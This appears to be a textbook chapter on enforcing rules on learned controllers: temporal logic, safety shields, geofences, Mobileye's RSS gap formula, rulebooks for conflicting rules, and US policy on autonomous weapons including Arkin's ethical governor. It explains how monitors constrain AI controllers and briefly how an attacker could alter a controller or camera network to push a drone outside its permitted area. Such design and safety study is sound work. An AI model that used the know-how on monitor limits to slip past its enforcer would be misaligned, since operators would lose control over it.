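|---|---|
| Never cross the fence | $G\,\neg\text{crossed}$ |
| Photograph site 3 eventually | $F\,\text{photo}_3$ |
| Stay out of zone B until clearance, which must come | $\neg\text{inB}\;U\;\text{clear}$ |
| Stay out of zone B unless clearance has come | $(\neg\text{inB}\;U\;\text{clear}) \lor G\,\neg\text{inB}$ |
| A valve that closes stays closed for two more steps | $G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}\big)$ |

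The two clearance formulas sound alike in English. If the controller never calls, a drone that waits outside all day breaks the stricter formula even though the drone has done nothing wrong, so the designer wants the weaker one. Designers can make many similar mistakes when translating an operator's sentence into logic, although the resulting formula has only one meaning.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) works with measured quantities and clock time. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators carry time windows. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres, then

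$$G_{[0,10]}\,(d \ge 5)$$

requires the drone to stay at least 5 metres away for the next 10 seconds.

An STL formula can also have a *robustness* value, which measures by how much a flight met or missed the rule. For $d \ge 5$ at a single moment, the value is $d - 5$. G takes the smallest value in its window, and F takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign. If the smallest distance during the 10 seconds was 7 metres, the robustness is 7 − 5 = 2 metres, so the drone would still have complied if every distance reading had been up to 2 metres too high. If a drone had to come within 3 metres of a site at some time in a minute and got no closer than 4.5 metres, the robustness is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 metres.

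The number depends only on the decisive moment, so a flight that dipped to 7 metres once scores the same as one that stayed at 7 metres throughout. When a formula combines different quantities, the designer also has to put them on a common scale, because the smaller of 2 metres and 3 metres per second otherwise has no physical meaning.

### Rules that a finite record can prove broken

An enforcer can act only on what has happened so far, so it matters whether a breach shows up in a finite record. A rule is a *safety property* if every violation does. Write $P(\sigma)$ for "the run $\sigma$ obeys the rule" and $\sigma' \preceq \sigma$ for "$\sigma'$ is a beginning of $\sigma$". Then, with $\sigma'$ finite,

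$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\,\sigma' \preceq \sigma\;\; \forall\,\tau \succeq \sigma' :\; \neg P(\tau).$$

The rule against crossing the fence is a safety property because nothing the drone does later can undo a crossing. The weaker clearance rule is also a safety property, since a record that ends with an uncleared entry already breaks the rule, whatever the drone does next.

A *liveness property* is a rule that no finite record can break, because every finite beginning has some continuation that obeys it:

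$$\forall\,\sigma' \text{ finite}\;\; \exists\,\tau \succeq \sigma' :\; P(\tau).$$

"Photograph every site eventually" is a liveness rule, meaning that no finite stretch of behaviour can break it. A drone that has circled the car park for three hours has not broken the rule, because it may still go and take the photographs. The stricter clearance rule has both a safety part, which forbids entry before clearance, and a liveness part, which requires that clearance eventually be given.

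The terms "safety" and "liveness" have little to do with harm. "Never take a blurred photograph" is a safety property, although a blurred photograph is usually harmless, and "put out the fire eventually" is a liveness property, although leaving a fire burning can be dangerous.

### What a monitor can do by halting, inserting and suppressing

The theory of which rules a monitor can enforce comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. He argued that a policy must meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it.

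- The monitor sees only the current run, so the policy must judge each run separately. This excludes a ban on leaking secrets, since whether an output gives away a secret depends on what the program would have printed in other runs.
- The monitor cannot see the future. If the record so far is unacceptable, it has to stop the program at once, because the program might end there, even if the next step would have put things right. An acceptable run can therefore have no unacceptable beginning.
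- The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Together these conditions define a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt its target can enforce only safety properties. Schneider describes such monitors as automata, machines with a set of states and rules for moving between them. His simplest example prevents a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The clearance rule also needs two states, but it forbids entry in the first and allows it in the second.

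Five years later Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it may also edit the run. Their *edit automaton* can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf. They require that its output always obey the rule and that it leave runs that already obey the rule unchanged.

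The added power comes from delaying actions. For example, the monitor can enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit, which is a liveness property. It holds back every action while the program continues as if each had succeeded. When the program attempts the audit, the monitor releases the whole sequence in order. If the program never attempts the audit, the monitor releases nothing.

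The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*, for which an endless run is legal exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are legal. These include every safety property and some liveness properties. "Close every file you open" isn't one of them if there are two or more files. A program can eventually close each file but overlap them so that one is always open. It then obeys the rule, but the monitor can never safely release everything it has held back.

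### Why a flying machine is harder

An enforcer on a drone has hardly any of that extra power. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an e-mail and then wait for the reply, because the e-mail has to reach the outside world to have its effect. It also cannot delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Both limits apply to motor commands. An enforcer can replace a command to turn left, but it cannot hold the command for twenty seconds until the rest of the flight proves legal.

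Halting is no longer a safe default either. A terminated program can't break any more rules because it takes no further steps, but an aircraft whose engine and controls have stopped will fall, possibly into zone B.

Schneider's paper gives a version of this problem, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property, because a record of one overlong wait proves a breach. But Schneider's monitors cannot enforce it, because they act by halting the program, and the wait continues after the program halts. Halting does work if the limit counts program steps instead of seconds.

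Gusts, clock ticks and the movements of other aircraft are also events that an enforcer can observe but not prevent. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that much of the older work on enforcement corrects a system only when its record is about to break the rule, which may be too late for a learned controller in a physical environment. The enforcer has to act earlier, as it does at the fence.

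### Deadlines: checkable does not mean achievable

A deadline turns the survey rule into a safety property. "Photograph every site within 30 minutes" becomes, for each site $i$,

$$F_{[0,1800]}\;\text{photo}_i,$$

with time in seconds, and a half-hour recording now settles whether the drone complied. But an enforcer that waits for the evidence learns at 30:00 that two sites are missing and can do nothing about it. To enforce the deadline, it has to track throughout the flight how much time the remaining journey needs.

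Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, do this with a control barrier function that measures spare time instead of spare distance. For a single moving target it is

$$b = \tau - \frac{D + w\,\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ the distance to the target, $w$ the target's top speed, $u_{\max}$ the machine's own top speed and $d_{\max}$ the largest disturbance. The formula assumes that the target flees at full speed and that the wind is always against the machine.

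Suppose the drone must reach a charger on a lorry within 120 seconds. The lorry is 700 metres away and can drive at 2 m/s, and the drone flies at 12 m/s in winds of up to 2 m/s. In the worst case, the drone must cover 940 metres at 10 m/s, which takes 94 seconds and leaves $b$ = 26 seconds to spare. If the lorry stays put while the drone hovers, the drone can take photographs for 32.5 seconds before it has to leave. If the lorry starts 1,200 metres away, $b$ is −24 seconds, and no controller can guarantee to keep the rule, although it is as easy to check as before.

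Yüksel and colleagues therefore start each training run only from states in which some order of visits meets every deadline in the worst case. In their first simulation, a learning program had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps while it learned to monitor another area. It complied in 99.56 per cent of cases during training. The second simulation added timed visits to two randomly moving targets, and compliance fell to 95.2 per cent. In both simulations, the program received less reward than one with no deadlines, because it had to keep leaving the area where it received reward.

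Most of the failures were late arrivals. When no command within the speed limit satisfies the barrier condition, the filter relaxes the condition by a heavily penalised quantity $\varepsilon$. A theorem bounds the lateness in terms of $\varepsilon$, but the solver chooses $\varepsilon$ during the run, so an operator cannot use the theorem to find the maximum delay in advance. The simulated machine could also change its velocity instantly, and Yüksel and colleagues leave a full treatment of more realistic dynamics to later work.

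### Building a shield for the clearance rule

A shield is an enforcer built from a rule about sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard construction for learning systems. The clearance rule is small enough that a reader can follow the construction by hand.

The rule becomes an automaton with three states: "waiting", "cleared" and "violated". From "waiting", a clearance message moves it to "cleared", and being in zone B moves it to "violated". Once the automaton is in "cleared" or "violated", it stays there.

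**The designer models the environment.** The model divides the quarry into three rows and four columns, and zone B is all of column 4. At each step the drone hovers or moves one cell north, south, east or west. In the north and middle rows, a gust may then carry it up to two cells further east. A wall shelters the south row from wind. The clearance may come at any step or never, and the shield reads any message before the drone moves.

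The shield pairs each of the 12 cells with "waiting" or "cleared", which gives 24 combinations, known as the *product*. In three of them the drone is in zone B and still waiting, which violates the rule.

**Solving a game identifies the safe combinations.** The drone chooses the moves, and an opponent chooses the gusts and the time of the clearance. The computer removes the three violations, then every combination in which each available move could, with some gust, lead to one already removed. It repeats the second step until there are no more to remove.

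Among the combinations in which the drone is waiting, the first pass removes column 3 of the north row, because even a move west to column 2 can end in zone B after a two-cell gust. The second pass removes column 2 of the north row, because a drone that moves west from there may be blown back to column 3. Column 1 remains because the drone can move south from there into the middle row, where a gust takes it to column 3 at worst, and then south again into shelter. A third pass removes nothing, and 19 of the 24 combinations remain. They form the *winning region*, which corresponds to the maximal safe set with the memory of the clearance added.

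In each remaining combination, the shield allows exactly the moves that keep the drone in the winning region whatever the wind does. The table lists these moves for a drone that is still waiting.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 (zone B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North row, windy | south | none safe | none safe | violation |
| Middle row, windy | hover, south | west, south | south | violation |
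| South row, sheltered | hover, north, east | hover, east, west | hover, west | violation |

Once the clearance arrives, the shield allows every move. No shield can protect a drone that starts in column 2 of the north row, even though it has broken no rule and is two columns from zone B. Similarly, no filter could stop the drone that was 30 metres from the fence and travelling at 20 m/s.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks an action only if some behaviour the model allows could then lead to a violation. Their game counts any history the model rules out as a win for the shield, so a single three-cell gust would void the guarantee.

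Designers can install the finished shield before or after the learned controller. A *pre-shield* gives the controller a list of allowed actions, and a *post-shield* checks the action the controller chose and replaces it if necessary. A pre-shield works only if the controller chooses from the list, so a controller that an attacker may have altered needs a post-shield.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several simulated tasks. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shield took 2 seconds on a desktop computer, and 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. A car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield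 made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score.

Their water tank example shows how a shield intervenes before a limit is reached. The tank must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The product had 602 states. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow from 94 could bring the tank to 100.

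In the grids and the tank, shielded programs also tended to learn faster, partly because they could update their estimates for the rejected actions as well as the executed one, up to four updates per step. The shield had to remain in place after training because nothing ensured that the finished controller would avoid unsafe actions without it.

All of this work was done in simulation, with small models and shields that read their inputs directly from the simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that shielding needs a model of the environment. The product also grows quickly, because ten independent two-state rules multiply the number of combinations by 1,024.

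Könighofer and colleagues describe how later work dealt with size. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and computed shields that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. This produced the safest Atari-playing programs at the time. Könighofer and others computed the shield during operation and only for the next few decisions, but could not guarantee how long the computation would take. Their method suits a machine that can safely stop and wait for the answer, which an aircraft cannot. For machines with continuous motion, no algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer in every case.

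### Continuous and larger systems

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) built shields for robots whose positions and commands are real numbers, and checked before deployment that the rules were *realizable*, meaning that the machine can obey them whatever the environment does. Realizability is stricter than *satisfiability*, which requires only that the machine can obey the rules in some course of events. The rules "be in zone B at noon" and "never enter zone B without clearance" are satisfiable together, because clearance may come before noon, but they aren't realizable, because clearance may never come. Somebody has to rank rules that conflict in this way.

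Their simulated robot crossed unknown rooms using a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances in a fixed set of directions. One set of rules prevented collisions, and another forbade repeating an action in the same position within a remembered period. When the shield remembered 100 steps and distinguished few actions, it ran out of allowed actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a finer division of the actions, this happened in none of the 500, but the check showed that such a dead end still existed, which testing alone would have missed.

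Kim and colleagues also imitated a dangerous controller by depriving a network of its lidar data. It collided in 78 per cent of runs. With the collision rules alone, it had no collisions but reached its goal in only 40 per cent of runs, often moving back and forth until time ran out. Adding the rule against repetition raised the success rate to 47 per cent, and choosing the allowed action closest to the network's command raised it to 69 per cent. About 1 per cent of these runs still ended in a collision, which the researchers attributed to the limited number of lidar beams. The proof covered the distances that the lidar measured, but an obstacle could lie between two beams. The shield did not yet run in real time.

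In 2026 shields were still rare in practice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame a lack of tools and the skill needed to write the environment model. Their software, TempestPy, computes shields and connects them to standard reinforcement learning programs. It works with probabilities and gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a risk,

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

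where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the chance of a later violation if the machine behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold, and falls back on the least risky ones if none qualifies.

The threshold does not cap the risk of a whole mission, because the shield may allow the same risk again at the next step. The formula assumes the safest possible behaviour after the action. TempestPy can replace the probabilities with an opponent for a worst-case guarantee. It generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds, but somebody has to supply one for a real machine.

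Other recent work tries to reduce what the designer has to know or compute. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits a large problem into linked smaller models and computes their shields in parallel. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models with uncertain transition probabilities. It calls a shield non-blocking if, under every transition the model admits, each action the shield allows leads to a situation where it allows at least one action. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts from a small safe set in a continuous space and enlarges it with data gathered during learning. It accepts each enlargement only after testing it on data that wasn't used to propose it.

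*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) applies an STL rule to a simulated F-16 engine controller. The rule requires the airspeed to stay within a band during the last seconds of each manoeuvre. The paper compares an unshielded controller, a conventional rule-based shield and a shield that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error margins from past prediction errors. The stress test combined a wrong aerodynamic model, slow actuators, noisy measurements and sudden changes of target speed. The paper reports that the conformal shield kept to the rule while performing nearly as well as the unshielded controller, and was more robust than the conventional shield. Its guarantee is probabilistic, because conformal prediction limits how often errors exceed the margin but not how large those errors are. The rule also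 does not restrict airspeed before the final seconds, so an aircraft could stall halfway through a manoeuvre, recover and still comply.

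## Rules set by operators and law, and what to do when they conflict

The clearance rule for the blasting area began as an ordinary site instruction, and an automaton with two working states could represent it. Most of the rules that bind drones and cars come from regulators, legislatures and commanders, who write for human readers. A designer has to turn each rule into a condition on quantities that the machine can measure. Some rules can be translated almost unchanged, but others lose part of their meaning because the machine can only measure a substitute for what the rule is about.

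### Geofences and height limits

A geofence is a boundary stored as map coordinates. The aircraft must remain inside a stay-in region and outside every stay-out region. For a polygon without dents, let $n_i$ be the unit vector pointing outwards across edge $i$, and let $b_i$ be the edge's distance from the map's origin in that direction. An aircraft at position $p$ obeys a stay-in polygon when

$$\min_i\,(b_i - n_i \cdot p) \ge 0,$$

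because it has to be on the inner side of every edge. To obey a stay-out polygon it only needs to be beyond one edge:

$$\max_i\,(n_i \cdot p - b_i) \ge 0.$$

A safety filter can use both inequalities directly, and a designer can cut an irregular site into pieces without dents.

Legal rules vary in how well they fit this form. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, lists three for small drones: stay within the pilot's line of sight, stay five miles from commercial airports, and fly no higher than 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground. The airport rule can be drawn as a circle on a map, but the height rule also needs a terrain model. If the quarry drone flies level at 100 metres above the rim and crosses a pit 40 metres deep, it will be 140 metres above the ground and in breach. Line of sight depends on where the pilot stands, on haze and on obstacles. A designer might substitute a maximum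 distance from the pilot, say 500 metres, but in fog the drone could stay within that distance and still be out of sight.

In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues call a geofencing system conceptually simple. It loads the limits, navigates within them, detects impending violations and acts to avoid them. They cite an unmanned aircraft that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona as an example of failure. Many autopilots already have a geofence function, but Stevens and Atkins point out in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* that it runs on the same hardware and software as the rest of the flight control. If the autopilot's position estimate freezes, its geofence will treat the drone as stationary while it flies away.

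NASA's Langley Research Center therefore built a separate device called Safeguard. *SAFEGUARD*, an earlier paper of the same name by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes the device as independent of the autopilot. It enforces regions, speed limits and altitude limits that the operator sets before the flight. In a test that NASA recounts, a drone flew a search pattern and then headed straight for its objective, and Safeguard shut it down. The drone fell into a net, damaged but possibly repairable.

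Cutting the power works even when the autopilot has failed completely, but it changes the safe set. Ignoring air resistance, a drone at height $H$ and speed $v$ travels a further

$$v\sqrt{2H/g}$$

before it hits the ground, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². From 80 metres up at 20 m/s, the fall takes about four seconds and covers 81 metres, roughly twice the 40 metres that the same drone needs to brake. Air resistance shortens the distance and a tailwind lengthens it. The ground below must also be clear of people, which a geofence alone doesn't check.

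### A traffic rule as a formula

Traffic law commonly tells drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front without saying how far that is. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's driver-assistance company Mobileye, supplies a number. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the car behind responsible for keeping a gap large enough that it will not hit the car in front, even if that car brakes as hard as the model allows. The minimum gap is

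$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its stopping distance, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. Checking the gap at the start and after both cars have stopped is enough for the proof, because the gap is smallest at one of those moments.

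Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² behind and possible braking of 8 m/s² in front:

12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58.2 m.

If the designer assumes that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the required distance drops to about 16 metres. The formula is exact, but the meaning of "safe" in the law now depends on four parameters that someone has to choose and justify.

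An RSS rule consists of a condition and a *proper response*, the manoeuvre that the car must carry out when the condition fails. The condition corresponds to the safe set of a Simplex switch, and the proper response corresponds to its backup controller. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the method, warns that proper responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel consumption. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on in one lane, where both cars are responsible for braking. It analyses the two situations separately because it assumes that a car must stop fully and change gear to go from one to the other.

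According to *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), RSS aims to ensure that a vehicle does not cause an accident, rather than that it is never involved in one. If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops dead, a rear car that left 58.2 metres and brakes at only 4 m/s² will hit it at about 64 km/h, although it obeyed the rule throughout. At 8 m/s², it would stop three metres short. Such exclusions are explicit in the 2022 introduction. Its example scenario assumes that no comet strikes, and by the same reasoning a car isn't responsible for a collision that another driver causes by cutting in recklessly.

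### Contracts between components

An *assume-guarantee contract* records who is relying on whom. It is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ states the conditions that a component assumes and $G$ states what it promises. A component meets the contract if all its behaviour satisfies

$$A \Rightarrow G.$$

For the quarry drone, a designer might write these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
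| Position receiver | a clear view of the sky, no jamming | position correct to within 2 metres |
| Motors and their electronics | payload of at most 1 kg | braking of at least 5 m/s² |
| Site office | nothing | a current map before each flight |
| Learned controller | nothing | nothing |
| Enforcer | all the promises above, and still air | the drone stays inside the fence |

The designer checks that some other component guarantees each thing the enforcer assumes. No component guarantees still air, so it becomes an operating condition that somebody must check before take-off. The designer then checks the receiver's assumptions in the same way, and finds that the drone loses its clear view of the sky when it descends beside a quarry wall. A replacement part is acceptable if it provides all the guarantees of the old one without adding assumptions. The learned controller doesn't have to guarantee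 anything because the enforcer's proof doesn't rely on it.

The arrow in the formula also means that if an assumption is false, the component meets its contract whatever happens. A drone with a 3 kg camera could fly over the road and still satisfy every contract in the table. The assumptions therefore need monitoring during flight, like the limits of the operational design domain.

### When the drone can't obey every rule

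Rules that are reasonable individually can together leave the system with no permitted action. If an enforcer treats them all as hard constraints, its optimisation problem has no solution, so it is better to rank the rules before a conflict arises.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a way to rank rules for the self-driving cars they were developing at nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning no violation. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$, there is a higher-priority rule that $y$ violates more than $x$.

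A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule may have priority over another, the two may have equal rank, or they may be incomparable. The rules can come from traffic law, local culture or customers' expectations.

Suppose a battery fault leaves the quarry drone with forty seconds of power while it is over a flooded pit. Twelve visitors are between the drone and its landing pad. Machinery blocks the way around them on one side, and the only route on the other side crosses the western boundary into an empty field. The drone must either leave its area or fly over people.

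The drone takes the detour if the rule about people ranks above the boundary, and flies over the visitors if the boundary ranks first. It could also ditch in the pit, which loses the aircraft but harms nobody and keeps it inside the boundary.

| Option | Flight over people (people × seconds) | Time outside the area | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the pad | 36 | 0 s | no |
| Detour over the field | 0 | 15 s | no |
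| Ditch in the pit | 0 | 0 s | yes |

The drone ditches if the rules rank people first, the boundary second and the aircraft third, but takes the detour if the aircraft ranks above the boundary. If the rulebook doesn't rank the boundary and the aircraft against each other, it excludes only the route over the visitors, and the designer has to add a tie-break between the other two. A drone with a geofence, an automatic return to its pad and no rule about people would fly straight over the group, because its designer has unintentionally ranked the visitors last.

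Under a ranking, unlike the penalties described earlier, doing better on a lower rule cannot offset a breach of a higher one. This prevents the drone from trading a person's safety for photographs. But the drone would also fly through an airport's approach path rather than pass over one person for half a second, unless the rulebook has a rule about airports at the top. Measuring a breach by multiplying people by seconds treats flying over twelve people for three seconds as equally bad as flying over one person for 36 seconds, and some designers would want to distinguish the two.

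Ranking people's safety above the boundary also creates a security problem. If the camera network detects a crowd that isn't there, through error or because an attacker altered the network, the drone can leave the permitted area. One defence is to set two boundaries. The drone may cross the inner one to avoid people, but the outer one takes priority over anything that depends on a learned component. The operator should settle the order of priority before take-off, since letting anyone change it in flight raises further questions of authority.

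### Limits on time, area and intent in US military policy

The main US policy on armed systems is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete each engagement within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon cannot do so, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing.

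That sentence has the shape of an enforceable rule. If $T$ is the deadline, $A$ the permitted area, $t_{\text{end}}$ the latest time at which the engagement could finish and $R$ the region that the weapon could pass through on the way, then

$$\text{continue} \;\Rightarrow\; t_{\text{end}} \le T \;\land\; R \subseteq A,$$

with terms added for any other constraint. Say that a commander allows a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to attack radars in a box of sea until 14:00. At 13:58 it detects a radar three minutes away. It must break off or ask, although it is still inside the time limit. If an enemy is jamming the radio link, only breaking off is left.

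The directive sets the form of the rule but lets commanders choose the numbers. An enforcer can keep a weapon within those numbers, but it cannot detect that the commander would have chosen different ones after seeing a hospital ship enter the operating area. The directive also has no list of forbidden weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

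The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, which could include retraining a network, can require a new review. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. The directive does not cover unarmed drones.

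The 2023 text may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could weaken testing, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, so the January 2023 version is best described as the latest public text. The Pentagon is also organising for wider use of unmanned forces. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets out plans for a new command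 for these forces to begin operating by October 2027.

Pentagon officials approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without providing them, and keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

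Changing the human's role from initiating strikes to monitoring them could reverse the enforcer's default. If a human must initiate a strike, the enforcer blocks any strike without approval, so a broken radio link prevents the strike. If a human only monitors, the enforcer may allow a strike unless someone objects in time, and a broken link would then prevent the objection. The reported passages do not specify which default a future system would have.

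Policy can also fail to reach the engineers who write the requirements. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of one official from each of ten military AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, which are guidance rather than binding rules. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it shows that the gap exists but does not measure how common it is.

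### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made an early and detailed proposal for putting the law of war and the *rules of engagement* (a commander's orders on when troops may use force) into software. His *ethical governor*, published with colleagues in 2009, stands between the software that proposes a shot and the weapon. People encode the rules in advance as prohibitions $F$ and obligations $O$, and the governor allows a shot only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it:

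$$\text{permit} \iff \Big(\bigwedge_{f \in F} f \text{ is respected}\Big) \land \Big(\bigvee_{o \in O} o \text{ applies}\Big).$$

The governor blocks attacks by default. In one simulated case, it blocked an attack on enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery because the site was protected. When the rules do allow an attack, a further step compares weapons and release points to find an option that achieves the aim with the least expected harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if that harm is too great relative to the target's military importance.

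Halting is a safe default for weapons, unlike for flight control, because a weapon that isn't launched does no damage. However, a munition already in flight has to divert or destroy itself. The difficulty is verifying that the governor's conditions are true.

### Which rules of war a machine can check

The dispute centres on two legal principles. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct force at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

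| Rule | What an enforcer can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | position against a stored boundary | who has entered the area since someone drew it |
| Time | a clock and the time needed to finish | whether the reason for the attack still holds |
| Target class, equipment | a radar's frequency, a ship's size | decoys, captured equipment, civilian look-alikes |
| Target class, people | whether someone seems to carry a weapon | whether that person is a fighter, wounded or surrendering |
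| Proportionality | a cap on expected civilian deaths | what the advantage is worth, and what is excessive |

Both sides can accept the first two rows, but they begin to disagree at target class. Those who favour encoding reply that a robot's errors should be compared with those of soldiers, who also misjudge these things, often because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. Arkin argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence.

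Sceptics answer that the governor can check "target is a combatant" only if another component has already made that judgement. Checking for a weapon is not enough, because a shepherd may also carry a rifle, and a fighter who has thrown his down may be surrendering or reaching for something else. If the component that makes the judgement is a neural network, the guarantee depends on the kind of software that the enforcer was meant to make harmless.

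Supporters of encoding proportionality reply that a commander can judge in advance that destroying a certain bridge before dawn is worth no civilian deaths, and set a cap of zero. The machine then applies the commander's judgement. Sceptics object that this judgement can become outdated. By four in the morning, refugees may be crossing the bridge, or the enemy column that made it important may have turned back. A sensor might count the refugees, but the bridge's remaining military value depends on the rest of the campaign, which the munition cannot observe.

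The area and time limits therefore also restrict where and for how long the weapon can operate on the commander's judgement. The tighter they are, the less the facts can change after that judgement is made. In a ten-minute window over open sea, little is likely to change that a predicate would miss. If the weapon operated over a city for a week, it would have to make most of the judgements itself, and the sceptics have the stronger argument in that case.

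The International Committee of the Red Cross draws a similar line. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Directive 3000.09 also distinguishes between people and equipment as targets, but only to decide which weapons skip senior review. In November 2026 a UN weapons conference gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays The Washington Post, the US and Russian delegations got the draft rules changed to remove a human check of AI-selected targets and requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably".

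Another disagreement is about where a rule should apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. An on-board enforcer checks where and when a munition strikes, but a server hundreds of kilometres away may have chosen the target.

A designer can let encoded rules forbid attacks but never authorise them, which avoids having to settle the philosophical question. A cap on expected deaths, for example, blocks some strikes and leaves a person to decide on those below it. A mistaken veto means a missed target, and people can die as a result if that target was about to fire. If a corrupted classifier labels a bus as a radar truck, the area and time limits still block a strike outside the permitted area or period, but only the person's decision can protect a bus that is within both limits.

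## Constraints stated in ordinary language

Distinction was hard to encode because another component first had to recognise the target. Household rules have the same problem. The rule "Do not put liquid near electronics" gives no coordinates, and it applies to laptops the robot's designers never saw, in kitchens nobody mapped.

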